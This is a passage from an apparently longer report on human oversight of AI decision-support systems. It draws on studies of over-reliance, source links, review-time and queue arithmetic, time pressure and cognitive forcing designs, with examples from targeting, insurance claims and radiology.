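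A check's independence affects d. In the earlier example of 1,000 military and civilian sites, the independent check rejected 72 of the system's 80 false flags, so d was 0.9. The check that used the system's own database rejected 16, so d was 0.2. With the other figures unchanged, the first check would be worth 4.5 units and the second only 1, so the second would not be worth running even at a cost of 2.

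A good uncertainty display can make a demanding check worthwhile. Suppose one output in five has a 20% chance of being wrong, and the rest have a 1.25% chance. The overall error rate is still 5%, but checking a doubtful output is now worth 16 units and checking any other is worth 1. A user who can tell them apart should run the 10-unit check only on the doubtful outputs. One chatbot user interviewed by Warren and colleagues wanted confidence ratings as a guide to "how much research I should put in myself".

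The formula leaves out the harm done when a check rejects a correct output. If 95% of outputs are correct, the check rejects a tenth of those, and each such rejection does 20 units of harm, the average harm is 1.9 units per output. That reduces the value of the check from 4 units to 2.1.

Users check too little when the loss falls on someone else. If the user bears only a tenth of the 100-unit loss, a check that takes 2 units of effort is worth only 0.4 to them, so they will skip it even though it is worth 4 overall. When detectives relied on a false facial recognition match, Kimberlee Williams was the one who went to jail. An organisation can make the check compulsory or raise the user's stake, as the 50-cent bonus did in the maze experiment. Otherwise, the designer has to make checking take less than 0.4 units of effort.

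### Links that few people open

Many language models now provide links to sources that users can check. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these links help. Each of 308 participants answered eight difficult factual questions. Before answering each one, they read an answer from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Theta's answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The links led to real pages that were mostly accurate.

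| Theta's answer came with | Participants correct when Theta was right | Participants correct when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Links only | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people follow Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Links without an explanation made people more accurate in both cases. But the best display for catching errors is not always the best overall. When Theta was right half the time, people did slightly better with links alone than with links and an explanation (52.6% against 51.5%). If the same rates held for a model that was right 90% of the time, people would do better with links and an explanation than with links alone (74.2% against 69.2%).

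Participants opened a link in only 26% of the cases where links were available, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open any. Those who opened a link also spent about a minute longer on the question. If opening a link caused the whole difference in accuracy, it led to about one extra correct answer for every eight times someone opened a link when Theta was wrong. The effect may be smaller, since people who open links may be more careful anyway.

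The choice of links may help explain why so many people who opened one still got the question wrong. One question asked whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. In one version of the answer they were shown, two of the three links led to pages about Brazil. A reader who opened only one of those would have learned Brazil's population but probably not South America's.

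Theta's wrong answer to that question also contradicted its own explanation. It answered yes, but the explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Three of the 12 wrong explanations had a contradiction like this. People agreed with them 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong explanations that were consistent. A visible contradiction seems to help, but most people still missed it or followed Theta anyway. The comparison rests on only three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways.

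Few people opened sources in a smaller study either. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Even then, the students' highest click rate on any system was about 12%, for ChatGPT. They hovered over references more often, but still less than a quarter of the time on every system.

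Links that nobody opens can do harm because they raise trust without any checking. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) cites an experiment by Li and Aral on a representative sample of Americans, in which links and citations increased trust even when they were wrong or invented. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot in a web browser. Citations made its answers seem more trustworthy, but participants felt no need to check the citations. When they did check facts, they often used the same sources as Copilot, which can reveal that Copilot misquoted a page but not that the page is wrong.

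People say they check more than these studies suggest. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 American chatbot users, 94.7% reported verifying answers some of the time. Click rates may understate checking, because searching elsewhere online was among the most common methods in the survey. People also question the chatbot itself, although its confirmation of its own answer is not independent evidence. In the conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, 28.7% of replies to a checkable answer disputed it or asked for support, for example with "Are you sure?"

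### Evidence in the same window

People check much more when the evidence is already in front of them. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims. Participants could open the two documents behind each verdict in the same window, without following a link. Sixty-four percent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any.

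Participants who had a written explanation were less likely to open every document: 55% to 57% did so, compared with 83% of those without one. Yet the explanations did not clearly increase over-reliance. Participants accepted wrong verdicts 36% of the time overall, with no significant difference between the groups. This may be because the explanations quoted the documents, so readers could sometimes spot a mismatch after opening just one.

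The set-up encouraged checking, because participants had up to five minutes per claim and could request more research without penalty if they did not accept a verdict. They did so for 27% of the correct verdicts. The researchers had also removed the names of the documents' sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign of credibility instead. A record of where each document came from would have given them a better basis for judging.

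The chatbot users whom Warren and colleagues interviewed also preferred drop-down panels with excerpts to bare links. The excerpts show the words in the source that support a particular claim, whereas with a bare link users would have to open the source and search for them.

A display can also show too much. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built a detailed provenance display for questions about research papers. It splits a language model's answer into separate claims and matches each one to a claim in the papers, along with the supporting evidence. Teal cards show claims from the papers that the answer includes, and red cards show relevant claims that it omits. Twenty-six NASA researchers used this display to edit a model-written draft, and did a similar task with a simpler display that showed the original passage when they clicked a highlighted sentence.

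With the detailed display, the researchers' trust in the model fell from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, but they changed the draft no more than before. On a scale where 1 means no edits, its similarity to the final text was 0.75, compared with 0.73 for the simpler display. This score measures how many words people changed, not whether they corrected the errors, so a few well-chosen corrections would barely affect it. The researchers also found the detailed display harder to use, and one called it cluttered. The instructions suggested about 20 minutes per task, and more than half complained about lack of time. "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint," one wrote.

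### Evidence for and against, without a recommendation

All these designs start with an answer and help the user test it. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes starting instead from the options the user is considering. In this approach, which Miller calls evaluative AI, the system would give evidence for and against each option without necessarily recommending one. For the vehicle in the farmyard, the screen would show what supports and contradicts "tank", "tractor" and any other possibility the commander raises.

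Fok and Weld use another maze to explain why an AI should show users the alternatives to its recommendation. The maze has three exits, and the user must decide which is closest. If the AI marks only a path to the exit it recommends, the user can confirm that the path is valid but not that it is the shortest. If the AI marks the shortest path to each exit, the user can compare them. Fok and Weld expect only the second display to improve decisions, but they have not tested this conjecture.

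Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, put Miller's idea into practice with a measure called weight of evidence. This is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which multiplied the odds in the 1,000-site example. Evidence for an option has a positive weight, evidence against it has a negative one, and the weights of independent pieces of evidence add up. The system's flag in that example had a likelihood ratio of 9, which is a weight of about 0.95 in base 10. A second, independent report of the same quality would bring the total to 1.9.

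In their experiments, people who saw evidence for and against each option made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than people who saw a recommendation. They also did better than people who saw only an explanation. However, under-reliance was slightly higher than with the recommendation. That increase is reasonable to accept where a wrongly accepted output does more harm than a wrongly rejected one, as with an air strike or an arrest. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies the same approach to images of skin lesions, showing evidence for and against several possible diagnoses of cancer.

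Users of evaluative AI still need a second source, because the system selects and weighs the evidence, and an outdated record can distort the case for every option. Adding up pieces of evidence also overstates their combined weight when the sources share errors. In the 1,000-site example, a confirmation from the system's own database should have a weight of only 0.09, but a display that treated it as independent might give it 0.95.

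Weighing several options also takes the user more effort than accepting or rejecting one. Miller acknowledges that recommendations may still be better for decisions at scale.

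## How long a check takes and how many cases people can review

Checking an output takes time, even with good evidence on the screen. Whether users can do so depends on how long a proper check takes, how long they have before the decision is due, and how many other cases they have to review.

### Time needed and time available

In the ICRC's tank example, the commander has to notice the recommendation, get a drone operator to look at the farmyard, compare the drone's view with the system's image, and decide. Suppose these steps take 1, 15, 6 and 8 minutes. The check then needs 30 minutes, and it is possible only if

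time to notice + time to fetch + time to compare + time to decide ≤ time available

Fetching the data takes half of the total time here. This is likely when the second source is independent, because someone outside the system has to find or collect the data.

Nuclear regulators have a careful method for measuring both sides of this comparison. A fire in a nuclear plant can disable safety equipment or the cables that control it, so some plants plan to send operators to work valves by hand. Where a fire could reach both the main equipment and its backup, American rules normally require physical protection, such as a barrier that withstands fire for three hours. A plant seeking an exemption must show that its staff could complete the manual work in time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set out how to judge such requests in *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator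 Manual Actions in Response to Fire* (2007).

The NRC measures the time available from when operators receive a cue to when harm would occur if they did nothing. The time needed is diagnosis time plus implementation time. Diagnosis time covers examining the data and deciding to act. Implementation time covers fetching tools and procedures, walking to the equipment, operating it and checking that the action worked. An estimate that included only the time spent turning a valve would be far too low.

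The NRC also distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. A crew that succeeds once in three attempts has shown that an action is feasible. The action is reliable only if different crews can repeat it dependably, under varying conditions, within the time available. The NRC expects plants to run timed demonstrations in which staff carry out as much of the action as possible, and to add a time margin. A panel of experts met twice in 2004 to work out how large the margin should be. They took a base time for each step and added time for whatever might slow the operators down. In 2014 the NRC revised separate guidance on manual actions to deal with uncertainty in both the time needed and the time available.

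A buyer of a decision-support system could run the same kind of test. Suppose 20 users each check a realistic case, and ten finish within 30 minutes and 18 within 42. A 30-minute deadline would be feasible, but half the users would miss it. The planner should estimate the available time just as cautiously. If the vehicle might drive away after anything from 40 to 90 minutes, the planner should assume 40, which means that even a 42-minute check would take too long.

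### A thousand cases for six reviewers

Most reviewers have more than one case. Six reviewers with eight usable hours each have a total of 48 hours a day, enough for 96 checks of 30 minutes. If the system proposes 1,000 cases a day, they have an average of 2.9 minutes per case, less than a fifth of the time needed to fetch the drone's view. Giving every case a 30-minute check would take 500 hours a day and require 63 reviewers.

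A manager with only six can have them look quickly at every case or fully check a selection. Suppose, as in the earlier cost example, that 5% of outputs are wrong and a full check reveals 80% of errors. The day's 1,000 outputs then contain 50 errors, and full checks on 96 cases chosen at random would catch about four of them. A quick look at all 1,000 would catch five if it revealed one error in ten, but it might catch almost none if reviewers had no time to consult the second source. If the system can flag 200 doubtful outputs, of which one in five is wrong, 96 full checks within that group would catch about 15 errors.

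Checking only selected cases leaves more than 900 unchecked, but the organisation knows which ones. If reviewers instead spread their time across all 1,000 cases, they approve every one, and the file doesn't show whether an approval took three minutes or thirty. An organisation therefore needs to record the time spent on each case as well as the decision.

In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, from internal documents, that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program called PxDx compared the diagnosis on a claim with a list of those for which Cigna would pay for the test or procedure. Doctors then signed off on denying the mismatches in batches. A former Cigna doctor said that a batch of 50 took about ten seconds.

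Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said PxDx was meant to speed up payment of routine claims and did not use AI. It also said the reviews did not deny anyone care because they happened after treatment, although a patient could still be left with the bill.

None of these replies gives a different figure for the review time. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours. Even at three minutes each, they would have taken 15,000 hours. Nobody can open a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors' signatures added almost nothing to what the program had already done. The doctors may still have been right about most of the claims, since comparing two codes is a simple task for software.

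### Why queues grow before the hours run out

Having enough hours on average does not guarantee a timely check, because cases arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. A simple model of a queue shows how much this matters. One reviewer completes an average of two checks an hour. Cases arrive at random, the length of a check varies randomly around its average, and the reviewer takes cases in order. In the long run,

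mean time from arrival to decision = 1 / (checks per hour − arrivals per hour)

| Arrivals per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Mean time from arrival to decision | Cases that take over two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 1 hour | 14% |
| 1.6 | 80% | 2.5 hours | 45% |
| 1.8 | 90% | 5 hours | 67% |
| 1.9 | 95% | 10 hours | 82% |

The check itself averages half an hour in every row, and the rest of the time is spent waiting. Reviewers can't use idle time to check cases that haven't arrived yet, so when several arrive together, they need spare capacity to clear the backlog. They have hardly any at 1.9 arrivals an hour, and at two or more the queue keeps growing.

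Sharing one queue among several people shortens delays, because a case then waits only when all of them are busy. With six reviewers, the mean time in the same model is about 43 minutes when they are busy 80% of the time and just under two hours at 95%. These are long-run averages, so a team that cleared its queue every evening would see shorter delays. But delays could be longer if cases arrive in heavier bursts than in the model, as can happen at the start of an offensive.

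The time allowed for a decision starts when the output appears, so waiting for a reviewer uses up some of it. If a decision is due within two hours and each check takes 30 minutes, a lone reviewer who is busy 80% of the time will miss the deadline in 45% of cases.

Reviewers can also shorten the queue by checking less. When 1.9 cases arrive per hour, cutting the average check from 30 minutes to 25 reduces the mean time to a decision from ten hours to two. A reviewer can save those five minutes per case, on average, by not calling the drone operator in a third of cases. A manager who watches only the backlog will see a large improvement and may not learn that the reviewer is making fewer calls.

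### How people decide when they are hurried

Hurried users may also judge the same information differently. Researchers have tested this mostly with tasks that take no more than a minute or two, and with all the information already on the screen. Their experiments therefore show how time pressure affects thinking, but provide little evidence about how long it takes to fetch new data.

The best evidence on professionals comes from *Stuck on Suggestions*, a study of 28 pathology experts. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown, after which participants could do little more with the image.

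The researchers measured how far each expert's second estimate had moved from the first towards the AI's, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its figure). The average rose modestly, from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. The countdown did not change how often the AI led an expert to abandon a correct judgement about whether the tissue had enough tumour cells for a DNA test, which happened in 7% of cases in both conditions. In those cases, the estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, but there were only 19 such cases in each condition.

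An earlier paper, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), gives nearly the same reliance figures, 0.49 and 0.55, but it seems to describe the same experiment, with the same 560 assessments, so it is not independent confirmation. It also reports that the experts' confidence barely changed, from 3.65 to 3.63 on a five-point scale. If that is typical, users will not notice that they are relying on the system more, and asking them whether they had enough time may not reveal a problem.

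Hurried experts still benefited from the AI overall. Their estimates were off by an average of 12.2 percentage points with the AI and the countdown, compared with 13.6 with neither. Time pressure is a reason to worry about cases where the system is wrong, but it is also one reason people want such systems.

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, found a larger effect in the general public. Participants used a set of logical rules to prescribe medicines to imaginary sick aliens. In the main experiment, 316 people treated as many aliens as they could in 20 minutes. Half saw two timers, one for the session and one for the recommended 60 seconds per alien. When the 60 seconds ran out, the only change was that the numbers turned red and went negative.

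Among people who saw the AI's recommendation at the start of each case, over-reliance rose from 41% without timers to 59% with them. Over-reliance here means agreeing with the AI when it recommended a wrong or second-best medicine. Average time per alien fell from 76 seconds to 41. These people's accuracy score, which gave half marks for a second-best medicine, fell from 0.77 to 0.74, while the score of people working without AI fell from 0.66 to 0.51. As with the pathologists, the AI helped people more when they were short of time, even though they caught fewer of its mistakes.

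In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, with timers in every other shift. Over-reliance did not clearly rise in the timed shifts, apparently because people who had worked with a timer kept working fast after it was removed. If professionals do the same, giving a team more time after a busy period may not be enough to restore its slower habits.

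A time limit can make people rush even when it is long enough. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 people whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants judged each review, saw an AI's opinion and could then change their answer. Without a limit, they took an average of 30 seconds. When they had to answer correctly within 30 seconds to earn a bonus, they took only 20. Under that limit, those who saw a written explanation from ChatGPT corrected fewer of their own mistakes and gave up more of their correct answers. The task was unusual because people judge such reviews correctly only about 55% of the time, so participants had little knowledge of their own to weigh against the advice.

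By contrast, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) found that people followed an AI's suggestion more often when they had longer to weigh it. In their study, *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, people gave a first answer to spatial puzzles and counting tasks before seeing the suggestion. The researchers set separate time limits for giving the first answer and for weighing the suggestion. The effect of the time allowed for the first answer depended on the task.

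These results conflict less if hurried people tend to keep whichever answer they encounter first. In the alien task, the AI's answer came first, and time pressure made people follow it more. The pathologists had made their own estimates two weeks earlier, so the AI's figure was probably the freshest in their minds. Participants in Cao and colleagues' study had just formed their own answers, and time pressure at the end made them keep those answers. This explanation does not account for why time pressure led some of Haduong and Smith's participants, who also answered first, to abandon correct answers. Still, it suggests that designers should know which answer users will encounter first before predicting how a deadline will affect them.

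### Giving more time to doubtful cases

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) works out when it is best to spend limited time on the cases where the system is least sure. The researchers first tested whether more time helps. Forty-seven people predicted whether students would pass a course, with an AI's prediction on the screen. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student and could not move on early. In some cases the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction. People rejected 48% of these false predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25.

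The researchers then divided cases into two groups, those where the AI reports low confidence and those where it reports high confidence. Their policy depends on one assumption with two parts:

- On low-confidence cases, giving people more time never makes their decisions less accurate on average.
- On high-confidence cases, giving people more time never makes their decisions more accurate.

The second part can be true if the AI is better than the person on those cases, because someone with time to reconsider may change a right answer to a wrong one.

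Under this assumption, moving a minute from a high-confidence case to a low-confidence one can never reduce accuracy. The best policy is therefore to give every high-confidence case the shortest time allowed, t_min, and share the rest equally among the low-confidence cases. Each of those gets t_max, where

(share of low-confidence cases × t_max) + (share of high-confidence cases × t_min) = average time per case

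The six reviewers with 1,000 cases have an average of 2.88 minutes per case. If 20% of the outputs are doubtful and each of the others gets one minute, each doubtful case gets 10.4 minutes. That is much better than 2.88 but only about a third of the time a proper check needs. The total time is the same, so the reviewers would still have to choose which doubtful cases to check properly.

In a second experiment, Rastogi and colleagues tested the policy on 479 people. Each AI-assisted group had an average of 17.5 seconds per student. Two of the groups had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 when it was high, and one of these was also told whether the confidence was low or high. A third group had 17.5 seconds for every student, and a fourth had a random mix of 10 and 25 seconds. Overall accuracy was between 61.0% and 61.9% in all four groups, with no clear difference.

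The policy did help in the cases it was designed for, provided that people knew the reason for it. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, people who had extra time and saw the confidence label were right 43.8% of the time, against 36% to 38% in the other three groups. The researchers did not test the label without the extra time, so the label may account for much of the improvement. People who never saw the AI's prediction were right in 61.8% of the same cases, with the same 25 seconds per case, so the extra time and the label together recovered only part of the accuracy that people lost by seeing the AI's wrong answer.

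The policy fails when the AI is confident but wrong, because those cases get the least time. In this experiment, the AI was right on 60% of all predictions and about 70% of its high-confidence ones, so about six of its 16 errors were among the cases that got only ten seconds.

Some confident errors come from outdated data. If a database still lists a school as a barracks, the system may misclassify the building with high confidence because everything in the record fits. A policy that sets review time by confidence would then give reviewers only one minute for the cases that most need checking against a second source.

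The assumption behind the policy can also fail if reviewers use extra time to obtain independent data. In these experiments, people used the extra time to think longer about the same facts. Independent data can improve decisions on high-confidence cases too, so the policy may no longer be the best one. The policy also treats every error as equally serious, but a confident recommendation to bomb a building deserves more time than a doubtful one to photograph it.

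Rastogi and colleagues advise keeping some time for high-confidence cases in case the AI's confidence is unreliable. Spending one minute on each would achieve little if fetching the second source takes 15. Fully checking a random few would be more useful. Suppose the six reviewers spend 16 of their 96 daily checks on high-confidence outputs. If 1.25% of those outputs are wrong, as in the earlier example, the reviewers will find an error about once a week. If 10% are wrong, they will find more than one a day. The random checks would catch only a small share of the errors, but the staff would soon know they could no longer trust the confidence score.

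### Whether faster analysis leaves more time to think

An organisation can use the hours that software saves for deliberation or for more cases, and extra cases use them up quickly. Suppose an analyst spends 40 minutes gathering information on a case and 20 minutes thinking about it. Six analysts working eight hours each can then handle 48 cases a day. If software cuts the gathering to five minutes, they can spend 55 minutes thinking about each of those 48 cases, or they can handle about 115 cases a day and still have only 20 minutes to think about each.

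| Cases a day | Minutes to gather information | Minutes left to think |
|---|---|---|
| 48, without the software | 40 | 20 |
| 48 | 5 | 55 |
| 115 | 5 | 20 |
| 200 | 5 | 9 |

If the number of cases stays at 48, thinking time nearly triples. If it rises to 115, or 2.4 times as many, the gain disappears, and above that people have less time to think than they did before they had the software. Systems that find new cases as well as analysing them increase the number of cases. Critics say this happened in Gaza, where officers reportedly approved targets in seconds, as a later section describes.

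People may also leave saved time unused. Haduong and Smith's participants used only 20 of their 30 seconds, and Swaroop and colleagues' participants kept hurrying after the timers were gone. In the first student experiment, where extra time did help, participants could not move on until the time was up. The next section covers such deliberate delays.

An organisation that wants to turn faster analysis into more careful decisions therefore has to limit the number of cases. The limit is the number of usable hours divided by the length of a proper check, less some slack for the queue. Six reviewers who need 30 minutes per check and want to be busy no more than 80% of the time should accept about 77 cases a day. Any further cases the system proposed would have to wait or go without action.

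### When there is no time to check

Sometimes a check takes longer than the time available. The nuclear industry addresses this when designing a plant. According to GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, the American standard ANS-58.8 sets minimum response times that a plant must allow before its safety analysis can rely on an operator's action. If the design does not allow enough time, engineers must automate the action or change the system.

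Designers could warn people earlier. The NRC describes a reactor where operators must take more than ten manual actions as the tank supplying the emergency cooling pumps runs low. Engineers set the low-level alarm high enough to give the operators time to act. A decision-support system can often give users more time by showing a provisional output while evidence is still coming in, so that they can request the second source sooner. However, earlier warnings tend to include more false alarms, each of which takes up reviewers' time.

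People can also do part of the check in advance. In the NRC's fire plans, operators take "preventive" actions as soon as they know where the fire is, without further diagnosis, because the planners worked out the response when they wrote the procedure. Similarly, before an operation, an armed force could have people who do not use the targeting database confirm the locations of hospitals, schools and shelters. During the operation, users would then only need to look up the result and make sure nothing had changed. Each check needs an expiry date, because a survey of buildings may stay accurate for weeks, while a record of who is inside one may be useless within the hour.

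If advance checks cannot cover everything, the organisation can limit the system to cases that leave enough time for checking. For example, it might accept recommendations about fixed buildings but not about moving vehicles. It could also let unchecked outputs lead only to steps that are easy to reverse, such as keeping a drone overhead or holding a payment for a day. Those steps often give people time to check the output. A later section explains how US guidance on medical software treats urgent decisions differently.

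If none of these measures works, the remaining option is not to use the system for that decision. Automating the action is acceptable where the automatic response is safe, as when a nuclear reactor shuts itself down, but an automatic arrest or air strike is not safe. If people have to approve outputs they have no time to check, the decision is still automated, and those people can be blamed when it goes wrong.

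Air defence is harder, because a crew that holds fire may die. A Patriot operator who sees what looks like an incoming missile cannot spend 30 minutes finding out whether it is a friendly aircraft. Commanders can deliberate earlier, when they decide where to place the battery, when to switch it to its fastest mode, and which routes friendly pilots will fly. They have hours or days to check those decisions against other sources.

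## Making users judge first or wait before they accept an answer

A user with enough time and a second source may still accept a plausible output after only a glance. Some designs try to prevent this by controlling when the output appears or what the user must do before accepting it, an approach researchers call cognitive forcing. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt a doctor who is about to settle on a diagnosis. Vasconcelos and colleagues explain the approach in terms of effort and reward, since a user who has to think anyway saves less effort by simply accepting the answer.

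### Anchoring and the order of work

The main reason to control the order is anchoring, in which the first answer a person sees influences their later judgement. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, measured anchoring in online shopping. They asked 278 people to consider buying four products for a friend. Everyone started with the seller's description. Some then read an AI summary of customer reviews before the reviews themselves, and others read the reviews first. Participants rated the product after each step.

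The AI summary influenced participants more when they saw it before the reviews. The reviews had a similar influence in either position, so they could still change the opinion of someone who had started with the summary. This is encouraging for designs that show evidence after an answer. But participants often underestimated how much the summaries had swayed them, and people are unlikely to correct for an influence they don't notice.

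A decision-support system can present a case in four orders:

| Order | What the user sees | Error it helps prevent | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine first | The case and the output together | Missing something the system found | Adopting a wrong output |
| Person first | The case alone, then the output once the user has answered | Adopting a wrong output without looking | Defending a wrong first answer |
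| Separate readings | The case alone; someone compares the two answers afterwards | Letting one answer influence the other | Settling a disagreement the wrong way |
| Advice on request | The case and a button that reveals the output | Being swayed on cases the user can judge alone | Never asking when confident but wrong |

In the ICRC's tank example, a machine-first screen shows the commander an image already labelled "tank, 85%". On a person-first screen, the commander identifies the vehicle before seeing the label and can then change the answer. With separate readings, the commander's answer is final before anyone compares it with the label. With advice on request, the commander may never see the label.

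### Three forcing designs compared

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of these ideas on 199 people recruited online. For each photo of a meal, participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour, choosing each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI identified the correct ingredient to replace in three-quarters of the meals. In the others, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else.

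Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, in some cases with a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. Others used one of three forcing designs:

- "Update" asked for an answer first, then showed the suggestion and explanation and let people change their minds.
- "Wait" displayed a message for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image before showing the suggestion.
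- "On demand" showed the suggestion only to people who clicked a button.

The table gives the results for finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong.

| Design | Followed the AI | Made another mistake | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 27% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 48% | 26% | 27% |
| No AI | – | – | 49% |

The three forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers, but people with no AI still did much better. The designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer making users answer first over making them wait.

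Across all meals, people found the right ingredient about as often with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). Since the AI was right for three-quarters of the meals, these averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% on the meals where the AI was right. That drop is too small to be certain, but it is what one would expect, because people who think harder about every suggestion will also reject some good ones. Forcing therefore suits decisions where following a wrong output does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

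Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. On average, they trusted and liked these designs only slightly less, and chance could explain those differences. Individual ratings showed more clearly that when the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. An organisation that chooses software based on user preference could easily pick the version in which users miss the most errors.

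Buçinca and colleagues also asked participants how much they enjoy effortful thinking (need for cognition) and split them in half by this trait. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers (both the ingredient and its replacement) from 2% to 11% in the half who enjoy it more. In the other half, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. The gains were more similar on the easier part of the task, finding the ingredient, where the first half improved from 8% to 29% and the second from 9% to 26%.

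Oddly, the half of participants who most enjoy thinking liked and trusted the forcing designs less than the plain ones. The other half rated the two about the same. Buçinca and colleagues therefore suggest that stricter forcing might help this second group without putting them off. They did not test this, and an employer might find it awkward to set different rules for staff based on a personality questionnaire.

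### What a wait can achieve

Buçinca and colleagues based the 30-second wait on a finding by Park and colleagues (2019) that a deliberately slow algorithm improved users' accuracy. Buçinca's team reasoned that people form their own answer while they wait, then compare the AI's explanation with it.

Making users judge first or wait can help only if they have enough information to form a judgment. A photo of a meal usually shows enough for a user to find the bread or the rice, but if the commander's image shows only a blurred rectangle, looking at it for 30 seconds will not reveal whether the vehicle is a tank. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller makes the related objection that forcing designs still explain only the machine's recommendation, so they don't help users with the other options they are supposed to consider.

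Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who writes for a statistics blog, is cautious about claims that small interruptions have large effects. A pause can help people who make mistakes because they are not paying attention. But some people, such as a commander who trusts an outdated target list, reason carefully from a mistaken belief, and telling them to stop and think is unlikely to change it.

Hullman proposes using a simple interruption as a baseline for more elaborate designs. If a new explanation display does no better than a pop-up asking people to think for a moment, its benefit may come entirely from getting them to pay more attention. Few of the displays in earlier sections have been tested against such a baseline.

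Another form of forcing gives people only part of the AI's explanation, so they have to work out the rest. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) report from earlier research that this can reduce over-reliance. But they warn that adding explanations to an already long and complex output may overload users.

### Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI

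*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether it matters when professionals see an AI's assessments. Nineteen veterinary radiologists, with a median of nine years' experience, examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessments from the start. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses first and could revise them after seeing the AI's.

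The AI flagged any finding it was at least 60% confident in. Radiologists who saw the AI's output first reported 71% of flagged findings, compared with 65% for those who answered first. Comparing findings just above and just below the cut-off gives a more precise test of the flag's influence, since they should otherwise be much alike. Among radiologists who saw the output first, the share of findings reported jumped from 20% just below the cut-off to 48% just above it. Among those who answered first, it rose only from 25% to 40%. The AI's extra influence on those who saw its output first came mostly from findings that were not critical to the animal's health, perhaps because radiologists looked harder for the critical ones.

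Seeing the AI first helped when it was right and hurt when it was wrong. On the findings where experts were expected to agree most, the results were:

| Order | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | 96% | 62% |
| Radiologist first | 94% | 66% |

The study had only 19 participants, so these differences are suggestive at best. Overall accuracy was almost the same in both groups (91% and 90%) and lower than the AI's 94%.

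Radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of 10,560 assessments after seeing the AI's answers, and kept their original answer in about 95% of the cases where the AI disagreed. Many of the answers they kept were probably wrong. Each finding could only be marked present or absent, so whenever a radiologist and the AI disagreed, one of them had to be right. The group's final answers differed from the AI's in 11% of cases and, judged by the majority view of at least ten other radiologists, were four percentage points less accurate. The AI must therefore have been right in roughly two-thirds of the remaining disagreements. Answering first kept the radiologists from anchoring on the AI's answers, but may have made them too reluctant to change their own.

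They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. This is a serious drawback if the first answer is meant to reveal cases that need a second source. Software could require a reason or a further check whenever the user's answer differs from the AI's.

Both groups spent an average of about 190 seconds per image, although a common objection to this order is that it takes longer. The radiologists had to examine the X-ray in either order. But their speeds varied widely, so a study this small could have missed a moderate difference.

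The experiment's software marked every finding "no" by default, so a radiologist could record a diagnosis as "absent" without considering it. Such a default can easily weaken a first answer. A form with no default would at least require the radiologist to choose.

Experiments with non-experts have given mixed results. As Fogliato and colleagues report, Green and Chen found that asking people for their own prediction first improved performance only slightly, and another experiment found no anchoring.

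### Double reading and the MASAI trial

A long-established alternative in breast screening is to have two radiologists read each mammogram. If neither sees the other's conclusion before deciding, the first reading cannot anchor the second.

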